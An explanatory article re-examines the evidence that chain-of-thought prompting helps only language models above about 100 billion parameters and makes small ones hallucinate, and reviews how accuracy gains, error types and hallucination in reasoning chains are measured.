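# Chain-of-thought prompting and hallucination in small language models: the evidence for a parameter threshold

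## Chain-of-thought prompting, model size and hallucination

Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting gets a language model to write out a chain of intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Earlier researchers had trained models to produce such steps. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got them by prompting alone, and reported higher accuracy on arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems. They also found that CoT prompting helps only models of about 100 billion parameters, and that smaller models write "fluent but illogical" chains and do worse than when they answer at once. A looser version of this threshold claim is that step-by-step prompting makes small models hallucinate.

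### How a model writes an answer

A language model computes probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of one), given all the text before it. To write a reply, it picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs again on the longer text. It does not delete earlier tokens, so any errors remain in the input for later ones.

A word problem from Wei and colleagues shows how CoT prompting changes a model's output. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many apples does it have? Under direct prompting, which asks for the answer alone, the model in their illustration gives 27 and doesn't show how it got that number. Under CoT prompting, the model writes that the cafeteria started with 23 apples and used 20, that 23 − 20 = 3, and that 3 + 6 = 9. Because the 9 is already in the text, the model then does little more than copy it to give the answer.

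Wei and colleagues tested whether the extra text in chain-of-thought prompting helps only by giving the model more computation to do. They used two large models, LaMDA 137B and PaLM 540B. In one run the models wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, and in another they wrote the steps after the answer. Both variants scored about the same as direct prompting, so the gain seems to come from what the steps contain and from their position before the answer. A wrong step in the same position can also lead to a wrong answer.

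There are two common ways to get a model to write a chain. Few-shot CoT prompting puts worked examples in the prompt, each with a question, its steps and its answer. The direct version of the same prompt omits the steps. Zero-shot CoT prompting uses an instruction and no examples. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, added the sentence "Let's think step by step" and let the model write its chain. They then fed the question and the chain back in, followed by a phrase to prompt the final answer. They needed this second pass because a prompt without worked examples doesn't show the model what form its answer should take.

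Both methods improved a large GPT-3 model's accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. The instruction raised it from 10.4% to 40.7%. With eight examples in the prompt, accuracy was 15.6% when the examples gave only answers and 48.7% when they included the steps. The CoT gain, which is accuracy with CoT prompting minus accuracy with direct prompting, was therefore 30.3 points for the instruction and 33.1 for the worked examples. The gain can be negative in large models as well as small ones. On CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge, the instruction lowered the same model's accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%.

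### Parameters and kinds of model

A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Google's 2022 PaLM models had 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters (8B, 62B and 540B). In the threshold claim, a "small model" is one well under 100B. Since 2025 the term has usually meant a model under about 10B, so PaLM 62B is small only by the first definition.

Models that differ in size usually differ in other ways too. A larger model does more arithmetic per token, so training it on the same text takes more computing power, and Wei and colleagues warned against confusing the effects of size and computing power. In their GPT-3 comparison, the largest model also belonged to a newer release than the three smaller ones. According to a footnote in Kojima and colleagues, its fine-tuning data ran to June 2021, while the data for the older release stopped in October 2019. If accuracy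 jumps at the largest GPT-3 model, some of the jump may be due to the newer data.

Size is even less closely related to quality among current models. *CSTutorBench* (2026) tested 11 models, from 4B to 120B, as programming tutors. A 9B model scored 79% and an 8B model 77%, while a 30B model scored 52%. The benchmark is small, with 17 questions, and does not measure CoT gains. With 11 models from six families, the researchers could not separate the effect of parameter count from the effects of model family and instruction tuning.

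Instruction tuning is one of several training stages, which produce three kinds of model. A base model has learned only to predict text. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes base models as completion machines, which may answer a question or continue with more questions. An instruction-tuned model is trained further on pairs of instructions and suitable responses, and often then on human preferences. A reasoning model has learned to write a long chain of thought before it answers, whether or not the prompt asks for one.

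Some reasoning models have a switch that turns this thinking mode on and off. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026), which studies the Qwen3 family, notes that the two modes share the same parameters. The switch therefore adds or removes the chain of thought without changing the model's size, which isolates the chain's effect much better than comparing two different models.

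No such experiment was possible in 2022, when the threshold claim was made, because reasoning models did not exist yet. Training ordinary instruction-tuned models on step-by-step solutions had also not yet become common. An 8B model from 2026 probably has little in common with one from 2022 besides its parameter count.

### Four kinds of error

"Hallucination" is a loosely defined term, so an example helps. Suppose a prompt includes a sentence from a local history, "The town's telephone exchange opened in 1883", and asks how many years this was after Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone. Bell patented it in 1876, so the answer is 7. The opening date is in the prompt, but the model has to get the patent date from its parametric knowledge, the facts stored in its parameters. A small model could go wrong in at least four ways.

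| Error | What the model might write | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | Bell patented the telephone in 1869. 1883 − 1869 = 14. The answer is 14. | The patent date is false. |
| Contradiction of the supplied text | The exchange opened in 1893. Bell's patent dates from 1876. 1893 − 1876 = 17. The answer is 17. | The supplied text gives 1883. |
| Reasoning error | The exchange opened in 1883. Bell's patent dates from 1876. 1883 − 1876 = 9. The answer is 9. | Both dates are right and the subtraction is wrong. |
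| Format failure | The exchange opened in 1883 and the patent dates from 1876 and the exchange opened in 1883 and the patent dates from… | The text repeats until it hits the length limit, and no answer appears. |

A benchmark that checks only final answers will normally mark all four wrong, even though they need different fixes. Giving the model a document that contains the patent date might correct the invented fact, but it would not help with the subtraction, which needs a calculator.

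Hallucination here means a statement presented as fact that is false or that the given source does not support. This includes invented facts and contradictions of the supplied text, but not arithmetic errors or endless repetition. Many researchers define the term differently. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods and say that not all errors are hallucinations, but they include a model's failure to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which could also be classed as a reasoning error. Huang and colleagues go further. One of their examples is a solution of 2x + 3 = 11 that correctly reaches 2x = 8 but then concludes that x = 3, which is a division error rather than an invented fact. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), another survey, also has a category of hallucination for logical fallacies.

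*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination more narrowly, as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or its input, regardless of whether the output is true. In the paper's example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked about the latest Summer Olympics and names the Tokyo games of 2021. After the Paris games of 2024 that answer is false, but it agrees with the training data, so it is not a hallucination by this definition. The distinction is useful for developers, who can fix outdated knowledge by supplying newer documents, but less useful to a person who has just received a wrong answer.

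Even with a fixed definition, some cases are hard to classify. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) concerns factual errors that a model makes partway through a chain because the surrounding text interferes, even though it has the relevant knowledge. The false patent date in the table could be such an error. To find out, one would have to ask the model for the date separately, outside the chain, and see whether it gives 1876.

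Format failures are easier to recognise, but also easier to overlook in a table of accuracies. Wei and colleagues noticed that their small models often gave no answer that software could extract. Such failures still occur. In one experiment in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), a Gemma model with its thinking mode on gave 12 unreadable answers out of 300 on one task and 16 out of 300 on another, but none with thinking off. The thinking mode was still far more accurate overall, but where chain-of-thought prompting changes accuracy only slightly, this many format failures could account for much of the difference.

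### Three questions about the threshold

Chain-of-thought prompting does harm performance in at least some cases. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), a 7B Qwen model lost 28.7 points on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks, when it had to reason in words before writing the code. This was the only statistically significant loss in the study, and the researchers did not explain it.

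Any such figure also depends on the model not reasoning when it is asked for a direct answer. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 models of up to 35B parameters to show no working, but the models still answered at length a third of the time. On mathematics, most of the long answers contained reasoning. The researchers therefore also tried a stricter method, beginning the answer for the model and stopping it a few words later. For one commercial model with its reasoning mode off, the CoT gain on competition mathematics was 2.7 points by the ordinary method and 16.0 by the strict one. The ordinary method can thus hide most of the benefit, and a model that appears to gain nothing from CoT prompting may have been reasoning in both conditions.

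The phrase "fluent but illogical" suggests that the harm is bad reasoning more than hallucination. Of the 45 wrong answers from PaLM 62B that Wei and colleagues sorted by hand, at most 7 involved hallucination. But those were answers to math problems, where the question usually supplies all the facts. A model has far more opportunity to make something up when the question is about history or medicine.

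In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) repeat that CoT prompting works only in models of sufficient size. They add that the required size keeps shrinking as methods improve and developers fine-tune models for CoT, and that distillation (training a small model on a larger one's outputs) can pass on methods of reasoning to models with orders of magnitude fewer parameters. If so, the threshold of 100 billion parameters reflected the models and training methods of 2022, and the harm from CoT prompting in small models may not depend on a fixed parameter count.

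A fairer test of size compares models from a single developer's series, since their training is likely to be more alike. Ariel and colleagues tested eight such series for the weaker claim that CoT prompting helps larger models more, which could be true without a threshold. On competition mathematics, the claim held in seven series when they only asked the models for a direct answer, and in four when they forced one. On a benchmark of logic and language tasks, forcing a direct answer instead raised the number from six series to all eight.

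## The 2022 measurements behind the 100-billion figure

Wei and colleagues tested three series of models, each in several sizes. Google's LaMDA models had 420M, 2B, 8B, 68B and 137B parameters, and its PaLM models had 8B, 62B and 540B. The researchers also used four instruction-tuned GPT-3 models from OpenAI, which they presumed to have 350M, 1.3B, 6.7B and 175B parameters. They tested two other models in a single size each, UL2 with 20B parameters and OpenAI's Codex, for which they gave no size. The first version of the paper covered only LaMDA. The researchers added PaLM in the second version, GPT-3 in the third, and UL2 and Codex in the fifth.

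"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" used the same eight handwritten worked examples before every arithmetic question, except in AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, where it used four examples from the training data. The models answered by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Each question got one attempt, except with LaMDA, whose scores are averages over five runs with the examples in different orders. Later researchers got better results by sampling many chains and taking the most common answer, so these figures probably understate what the larger models could do with a chain.

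### Gains by size

The table gives accuracy on GSM8K for the models from 6.7B upwards. The four smaller models all lost between 1.7 and 2.2 points.

| Model | Direct (%) | CoT (%) | CoT gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 6.7B | 4.0 | 2.4 | −1.6 |
| LaMDA 8B | 3.2 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| PaLM 8B | 4.9 | 4.1 | −0.8 |
| UL2 20B | 4.1 | 4.4 | +0.3 |
| PaLM 62B | 9.6 | 29.9 | +20.3 |
| LaMDA 68B | 5.7 | 8.2 | +2.5 |
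| LaMDA 137B | 6.5 | 14.3 | +7.8 |
| GPT-3 175B | 15.6 | 46.9 | +31.3 |
| PaLM 540B | 17.9 | 56.9 | +39.0 |

CoT prompting lowered accuracy in all seven models under 10B and raised it in all the larger ones. The effect turned from a loss to a gain between 8B and 20B, although the gain for the 20B model, UL2, was only 0.3 points, or about four questions out of 1,319. At 62B the gain was 20.3 points, more than twice that of LaMDA 137B, which has over twice as many parameters.

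Wei and colleagues give the 100B figure in their main text, and in an appendix they write that CoT prompting hurts most models under 10B. Neither statement covers models between 10B and 100B, so it helps to look at those separately. Wei and colleagues ran every model on five arithmetic and five commonsense benchmarks. The next table, which excludes Codex, counts how often CoT prompting beat direct prompting.

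| Model size | Comparisons | CoT higher | Equal | CoT lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10B (7 models) | 70 | 20 | 2 | 48 |
| 20B to 68B (3 models) | 30 | 26 | 0 | 4 |
| 137B to 540B (3 models) | 30 | 27 | 0 | 3 |

By this count, the models from 20B to 68B look much closer to the models above 100B than to those below 10B. The count is crude, since it treats a difference of 0.2 points the same as one of 20, and the gains in the middle group were usually smaller. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the claim that only models of about 100B gain anything.

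Read as an order of magnitude, "about 100B" would cover PaLM 62B and LaMDA 68B, which are closer to 100B than to 10B, but not UL2, which has 20B parameters. UL2 gained from chain-of-thought prompting on nine of the ten benchmarks. Its arithmetic gains were at most 3.1 points, but its score on SayCan, a set of planning tasks for a household robot, rose from 20.0% to 41.7%.

The three series also had no models between 8B and 62B. Chain-of-thought prompting went from lowering GSM8K scores to raising them somewhere between 8B and 68B for LaMDA, 8B and 62B for PaLM, and 6.7B and 175B for GPT-3. A single threshold anywhere between 8B and 62B would fit all three series, while one at 100B would fit only GPT-3.

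Differences in training probably explain part of why PaLM 62B gained so much more than LaMDA 68B. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists the computation used to train various models, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). LaMDA 68B took 1.3 × 10²³ operations, PaLM 62B took 2.9 × 10²³, and GPT-3 175B took 3.1 × 10²³. PaLM 62B therefore had about a third of GPT-3's parameters but nearly the same training computation, and both gained at least 20 points.

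The models differ in more than computation. Wei, Tay and colleagues found 14 other tasks on which PaLM 62B did better than chance while LaMDA 137B and GPT-3 175B did not. They suggest that PaLM may have had better training data, including more code and more languages than LaMDA's, and they mention that it encodes numbers digit by digit. The digit encoding could plausibly help with written arithmetic. Nobody had tested these explanations separately, because each test would have required training another model of that size, which was too expensive.

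### Gains by type of question

The benefit of chain-of-thought prompting depended heavily on how many steps a problem needed. The score on MAWPS, one of the arithmetic benchmarks, is an average over four sets of problems. Problems in the easiest set, SingleOp, need one operation, while those in MultiArith need several. With chain-of-thought prompting, PaLM 62B's accuracy fell from 87.9% to 85.6% on SingleOp and rose from 7.3% to 73.7% on MultiArith. Nearly all of its gain on MAWPS came from the multi-step problems.

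The same split produces results that contradict the threshold in both directions. With chain-of-thought prompting, PaLM 8B, well under any proposed threshold, rose from 4.2% to 15.8% on MultiArith. GPT-3 175B lost 2.1 points on SingleOp, where it already scored 90.9% without it. PaLM 8B is unusual among the small models, though. It gained 1.5 to 4.3 points on four of the five arithmetic benchmarks and lost only on GSM8K, whereas LaMDA 8B lost on all five.

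Model size was even worse at predicting whether CoT prompting would help on the commonsense benchmarks. With CoT prompting, UL2 rose from 34.2% to 51.4% on CommonsenseQA, while GPT-3 175B fell from 79.5% to 73.5% and Codex from 82.3% to 77.9%. Kojima and colleagues saw a similar drop in the same GPT-3 model with the instruction alone, and found that some of its chains ended by naming several of the five options instead of one.

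Wei and colleagues also used two artificial tasks, in which the worked examples already contain the full method and the model only has to apply it to new names. One was to join the last letters of a first name and surname, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn". The other was to work out whether a coin is still heads up after some people flip it and others don't. The researchers wrote that small models still fail at these tasks, and that the ability arises only at 100B parameters. But on the letter task, CoT prompting raised the accuracy of models smaller than that, from 2.6% to about 18% for PaLM 8B, from 4.4% to about 52% for LaMDA 68B, and from 6.8% to about 85% for PaLM 62B. On the coin task, PaLM 62B reached 96.8% with CoT prompting.

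PaLM 540B did much better than PaLM 62B on longer versions of the letter task. When the names had four words and the examples had only two, PaLM 540B got 63.0% right and PaLM 62B got 13.4%. So the larger model was better at applying the method to names longer than those in its examples, but this advantage is gradual, and PaLM 62B had already learned the short version well.

### Scores near zero

The small models scored so low on GSM8K under direct prompting that chain-of-thought prompting could not reduce their scores by much. LaMDA 8B answered about 42 of the 1,319 questions correctly under direct prompting and about 21 with a chain of thought, so it was failing at the task either way. PaLM 8B's score fell by 0.8 points, or about 11 questions, which could easily be chance.

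This limits what the benchmark can show about harm, because a model that gets 3% right has few correct answers to lose when it is asked for steps. Easier problems are more informative. On SingleOp, where a problem can be as simple as adding seven bottle caps to seven, GPT-3 6.7B fell from 13.5% to 3.9%, or from about 76 correct answers to about 22 out of 562. PaLM 8B had a much higher direct score on the same problems and rose from 41.8% to 46.6%.

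The two models are close in size, so parameter count cannot explain why chain-of-thought prompting hurt one and helped the other. They were trained differently, and PaLM 8B was better at these sums to begin with, solving many of them without a chain of thought. A model may need a certain level of skill at single steps before writing out several of them helps, but two models are too few to tell.

### Different releases and different prompts

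Kojima and colleagues tested both the older and newer releases of the largest instruction-tuned GPT-3 model, along with the original GPT-3 series, which had no instruction tuning. Their results help show how much of GPT-3's jump at 175B came from the newer release. The table gives each model's accuracy on MultiArith.

| Model | Direct, 8 examples (%) | CoT, 8 examples (%) | Direct, no examples (%) | CoT instruction only (%) |
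|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3 6.7B | 4.0 | 6.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Original GPT-3 175B | 8.1 | 44.3 | 3.3 | 19.0 |
| Instruction-tuned, second largest | 4.8 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Instruction-tuned, largest, older release | 14.0 | 36.8 | 8.0 | 47.8 |
| Instruction-tuned, largest, newer release | 33.7 | 93.0 | 17.7 | 78.7 |

With eight examples, the second-largest instruction-tuned model scored 1.0 point lower with CoT prompting. The largest gained 22.8 points in the older release and 59.3 in the newer one. If both versions of the largest model had the same number of parameters, more than half of the apparent jump with size came with the change of release. Kojima and colleagues had no official sizes for these models and assumed, based only on the names, that the order of sizes matched the original series.

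The original series is a cleaner comparison and provides the best support here for the threshold claim. When the worked examples included steps, the scores of its three smaller models, from 0.3B to 6.7B, changed by −3.4 to +2.3 points, while the 175B model gained 36.2 points. That difference can't be attributed to a newer release. The series doesn't show where between 6.7B and 175B the gain began.

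Kojima and colleagues also tried the step-by-step instruction on five other models with 1.5B to 13B parameters. All five scored under 4% on MultiArith with or without the instruction, which changed their scores by between −1.7 and +0.4 points. The largest loss was about 10 of the 600 problems. The researchers concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning is "not effective" in smaller models. This claim is milder than Wei and colleagues' and fits such low scores better.

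The size at which a gain appears also depends on the prompt. On GSM8K, Kojima and colleagues found that the instruction raised PaLM 8B from 2.1% to 2.4%, PaLM 62B from 7.0% to 10.5%, and PaLM 540B from 12.5% to 43.0%. PaLM 62B gained only 3.5 points with the instruction, but 20.3 with worked examples, as the first table shows. At 540B the gains were much closer, at 30.5 points with the instruction and 39.0 with worked examples. Perhaps the 62B model could follow a demonstrated method but not produce one without an example. Whatever the reason, a researcher who had tried only the instruction would have put the threshold for PaLM much higher than one who had tried only worked examples.

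### Format failures, reasoning errors and invented facts

The steepest losses among small models look like format failures. GPT-3 350M fell from 20.6% to 0.9% on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions such as whether a pear would sink in water. Random guessing would score about 50%, so a model that always answered yes or no could score 0.9% only by identifying nearly all the correct answers and giving the opposite. It is far more likely that the model almost never wrote an answer the scoring software could find. If half of the answers it found were correct, fewer than 2 in 100 outputs contained a usable yes or no.

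LaMDA 420M shows the same pattern less severely. Its score fell from 46.4% to 24.9% on StrategyQA, and from 23.5% to 8.3% on AQuA, where guessing among the five options would score 20%. These two drops and the one for GPT-3 350M are the largest on any of the ten benchmarks, and all three scores end well below chance. Bad reasoning alone would not push scores that low, because a model that reasons badly and then picks an option is still right some of the time.

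Missing answers can also create false gains. The task in one commonsense benchmark is to judge whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Under direct prompting, GPT-3 1.3B and GPT-3 6.7B both scored 0.0%, while the much smaller LaMDA 420M scored 50.0%. With CoT prompting, the two GPT-3 models scored 26.9% and 4.4%. The count above includes both results as wins for CoT prompting, but both scores are far below the 50% expected from random guessing.

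Wei and colleagues attributed small models' missing answers to repetition and to reasoning chains that never reached a conclusion, but did not report how often this happened. They also pointed to weak arithmetic and trouble with symbol mapping, which means putting the right numbers or letters in the right places. They did not list invented facts among these reasons.

The researchers analyzed errors more closely in two models that CoT prompting had helped, one of which was PaLM 62B. They attributed 20 of its 45 wrong answers to misunderstanding the problem and 18 to leaving out a single step. The other 7 were a mix of hallucinations, repetitive outputs and symbol mapping errors.

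Two of their examples come from the larger groups of errors. In a problem about cutting a 4-foot wire into 6-inch pieces, PaLM 62B multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while PaLM 540B converted 4 feet to 48 inches, divided by 6 and got 8. In a problem about a grocery order, the smaller model added a percentage fee and a delivery charge but left out the tip, which the larger one included. Neither mistake involves a made-up fact. According to Wei and colleagues, scaling from 62B to 540B fixed a substantial portion of the errors in all three groups.

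The researchers read 50 wrong answers to GSM8K questions from the other model, LaMDA 137B. In 23 of them, the chain was almost right: 4 had only a calculation error, 8 had a wrong number or symbol in an otherwise sound solution, and 11 lacked one step. The remaining 27 needed major changes, mostly because the model had misunderstood the question. Eight of those 27 were also incoherent, meaning that some statement did not follow from earlier ones or violated basic knowledge of the world. Hallucination in the narrow sense could account for some of those eight, but they did not separate it from faulty logic.

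Kojima and colleagues counted factual mistakes separately when they sorted 50 wrong MultiArith answers. The answers came from the largest instruction-tuned GPT-3 model they tested, after it was given the step-by-step instruction. Factual mistakes made up 2% (one answer) and logical mistakes 68%.

These samples are weak evidence about why small models got worse. None came from a model under 10B parameters, where the losses occurred. The researchers also did not select questions that a model had answered correctly under direct prompting but wrongly with a chain, which are the cases to check for harm. Wei and colleagues described the smallest models' outputs as "fluent but illogical" after reading them, but gave no counts.

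"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" includes an example of a large model inventing a fact in its chain of thought. When asked whether it is plausible that Nazem Kadri "was out at home", LaMDA 137B correctly identified Kadri as a hockey player, but then placed being out at home in hockey instead of baseball and answered yes. CoT prompting still raised the model's accuracy on the sports understanding benchmark from 59.5% to 85.8%, so it can improve accuracy substantially even when some chains contain hallucinations.

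### How the claim changed in later papers

Wei, Tay and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the trend from the smaller ones. They also call a prompting method emergent if it doesn't help, or does harm, until the model is large enough. CoT prompting is one of their main examples.

The 100B figure seems to be 68B rounded up. The text of "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" says that CoT prompting overtakes direct prompting at about 10²³ training operations, or about 100B parameters. For math word problems, the paper's table of emergent abilities lists 1.3 × 10²³ operations and 68B parameters, with LaMDA. The table lists 62B for StrategyQA, with PaLM, and 175B for the step-by-step instruction, with GPT-3.

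"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" does not claim that a specific scale is necessary for an ability to appear. It says that better data, training methods or model designs might bring the same abilities to smaller models. It also notes that scoring only the final answer can hide gradual progress in the steps before it.

They had a recent example of a threshold falling. In early experiments, instruction tuning had harmed models of 8B or smaller and helped only at 68B, which they again rounded to about 100B in the text. Shortly afterwards, other researchers got similar results with an 11B model of a different design. The paper's table contains an even smaller figure for written steps. When researchers fine-tuned LaMDA models to write out the intermediate results of eight-digit additions, the steps helped from 40 million parameters upwards. Those models were trained on one narrow task,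 so the result doesn't contradict the results for prompting, but it does show that even a tiny model can use what it has written.

Later surveys dropped many of these qualifications. Huang and Chang (2022), in *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote that reasoning ability may emerge at a certain scale, "such as models with over 100 billion parameters". The original figure of 68B had become a lower limit of 100B, and it now applied to the ability to reason rather than the benefit of a prompting method. Huang and Chang wrote only that reasoning "seems" to be an emergent ability, but on that basis they suggested that using large models for general reasoning problems may be more effective than training small ones for specific tasks. They did not describe the failures of small models as hallucination.

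*Towards Better Chain-of-Thought Prompting Strategies* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2023) states that CoT prompting typically has no positive effect below about 10B parameters, and that performance rises suddenly above that size. This threshold is closer to the appendix results of Wei and colleagues than to the 100B figure. The paper adds that "prompting small models with CoT will commonly lead to hallucination", often in the form of fluent but illogical text.

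Yu and colleagues reported no new measurement to support the change of wording. They cite a general survey of hallucination for the term and Wei and colleagues for the description. The new wording is accurate enough if hallucination includes faulty logic, as it does in Huang and colleagues' survey of hallucination. But a reader who takes hallucination to mean made-up facts will read the new wording as a claim that the 2022 experiments did not test.

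## How hallucination in a chain is measured

Comparing a small model's accuracy with and without written steps cannot show whether the steps make it invent facts. More detailed measures separate hallucinations from other errors, but they take more work and depend more on the judgment of the person or model doing the checking.

### Accuracy on the same questions

The coarsest measure is the CoT gain. When both prompts use the same questions, it depends only on the questions where the outcome changes. Let W be the number that a model gets wrong directly and right with a chain, L the number it gets right directly and wrong with a chain, and n the number of questions. In percentage points:

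CoT gain = 100 × (W − L) / n

*MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper about a Yiddish language model, explains McNemar's exact test, a suitable significance test. The test gives the probability of a split between W and L at least as uneven as the one observed, if each changed question were equally likely to go either way. Suppose accuracy rises from 60 to 66 out of 100. If only six questions changed, all from wrong to right, that probability is 3%. If 30 changed, 18 from wrong to right and 12 from right to wrong, it is 36%. Both cases have the same two accuracies, so a reader given only those cannot tell a solid gain from a doubtful one.

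Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error of the paired difference. When answers are either right or wrong, the square of this standard error is approximately [(W + L)/n − ((W − L)/n)²]/n. The six-point gain then has a 95% margin of error of about 5 points in the first case and 11 in the second.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates how far apart two models' scores must be for significance at the 5% level on HumanEval, which has only 164 questions. If each model gets about half of them right, the difference must be 11 points when the analysis ignores that both models answered the same questions. A paired analysis, which compares the models question by question, needs about 8 points, or 2 to 4 if the models also answer each question many times. The same calculation applies to two prompts given to one model. By this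 standard, the 7B Qwen model's 28.7-point loss on HumanEval is far too large to be noise, while a 3-point loss from a single run could be noise.

Published margins of error can also be too narrow. On DROP, a reading benchmark with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 once the calculation accounted for questions sharing a passage.

Even a precise CoT gain gives no information about the kind of error, and improvements on some questions cancel losses on others.

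### Wrong, declined and unreadable answers

A model that says it doesn't know the answer has not hallucinated, but plain accuracy counts its reply as wrong. SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, grades such replies separately from incorrect answers. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) defines the three grades. A correct reply contains the full reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. An incorrect reply contradicts the reference answer, even if the model hedges. Any other reply is "not attempted".

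With C correct and I incorrect replies to n questions, the main scores are:

- overall correct: C / n
- correct given attempted: C / (C + I)
- F-score, the harmonic mean of those two: 2C / (n + C + I)
- penalized score: (C − pI) / n, where p is the cost of a wrong answer

Results for three of the models they tested show why the separation matters. All figures are percentages except those in the last column, which are penalized scores with p = 1, multiplied by 100.

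| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Incorrect | F-score | Penalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6 | 0.9 | 90.5 | 8.6 | −81.9 |
| o1-mini (a reasoning model) | 8.1 | 28.5 | 63.4 | 9.4 | −55.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 75.3 | 19.6 | 8.2 | −14.5 |

GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku have almost the same F-score, but GPT-4o-mini gave more than four times as many false answers. The F-score also rewards guessing, because one more guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. A model with an F-score of 9% therefore benefits from any guess with better than a 4.5% chance. With a penalty of p = 9 for each wrong answer, a guess raises the expected score only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. If a chain leads a model to decline questions it would otherwise have guessed at, its hallucinations can fall while its accuracy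 stays the same. A comparison of prompts should therefore report the share of incorrect answers under each.

SimpleQA has no grade for format failures. A reply that repeats itself until it hits the length limit neither gives the reference answer nor contradicts it, so under SimpleQA's definitions it counts as "not attempted", the same grade as an admission of ignorance. Software that looks for a matching answer would mark it wrong. Small models produce enough of these replies that format failures need a fourth category.

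A judge model usually assigns the grades. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues used ChatGPT, and when they read 300 graded replies, they disagreed with two of the grades. The reference answers had a higher estimated error rate, about 3%. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) later removed wrong labels and near-duplicate questions, leaving 1,000 questions, and revised the judge's instructions. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) adds an "unknown" grade for when the judge is unsure and averages three grades for each reply.

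Different judges mostly agree on short answers. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave the same grade to 98.2% of 4,160 replies, and most of the disagreements involved partial or otherwise unclear answers. However, two judges can agree and both be wrong. Comparing a name with a reference answer is also easier than deciding whether a paragraph of reasoning is true.

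### Answers that change from right to wrong

Sorting the questions by their outcome under each prompt gives a two-by-two table. Here is an invented one for 100 questions.

| | Right with a chain | Wrong with a chain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right directly | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Wrong directly | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Accuracy is 60% under both prompts, so the CoT gain is zero, but the outcomes differ on 24 questions. The correct-to-wrong rate is L/n, or 12%. Some researchers may instead divide by the 60 questions the model got right directly, which gives 20%, so it is important to check the denominator. With 60% accuracy under both prompts, the outcomes could differ on as many as 80 questions, if only 20 were right under both.

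Some of the 12 losses might have happened without a chain. Models often choose tokens partly at random, so they may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. If the chance of a right answer is p, the chance that the first of two runs is right and the second wrong is p(1 − p). In one of Miller's examples, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, so the average of p(1 − p) is 1/6. About 17 questions in 100 would then go from right to wrong between two identical runs, which is a higher rate of loss than in the invented table, and another 17 would go from wrong to right.

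Repeated sampling under one prompt is therefore a necessary control. If the model answers the same 100 questions directly a second time and 9 answers go from right to wrong, the chain accounts for only about 3 of the 12 losses. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes this kind of check, comparing two samples from the same model, where any apparent effect must be noise.

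A better method still is to sample each question several times under both prompts and compare the success rates. A fall from nine right answers in ten to one in ten is almost certainly real, while a fall from six to five could easily be chance. In Miller's example, sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the choice of questions also adds variance.

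Greedy decoding, which Wei and colleagues used for most of their 2022 tests, hides this variation but does not solve the problem. If a model must choose between two one-word answers, greedy decoding always picks the right one when its probability is 51% and never picks it at 49%, so a tiny effect of the prompt can look like a complete reversal. Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, just to reduce noise, and gives a true/false example where doing so triples the smallest achievable variance. With greedy decoding, a more useful control is a second direct prompt in different words.

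### Checking the steps

In step-level checking, people or a judge model with a search engine split the chain into statements and check each one against a source. The result can be the share of statements that are false or the share of chains that contain at least one false statement. The second figure rises with chain length. If every step had an independent 5% chance of being false, 14% of three-step chains and 40% of ten-step chains would contain a false step. A model that writes longer chains can therefore look less truthful on the second figure even when its share of false statements is no higher.

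A false chain can still end in a right answer. In the earlier example, a telephone exchange opened in 1883, seven years after Bell's patent of 1876. A model might write that the exchange opened in 1893 and the patent dates from 1886, and still answer 7. A model can also get both dates and the subtraction right, then choose the wrong letter from a list of options.

Multiple-choice questions make it more likely that a model will answer correctly by luck. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) describes models that guess the right option despite faulty reasoning, sometimes before writing any reasoning. Others make a small arithmetic error and still choose the right option because it is the closest to their result.

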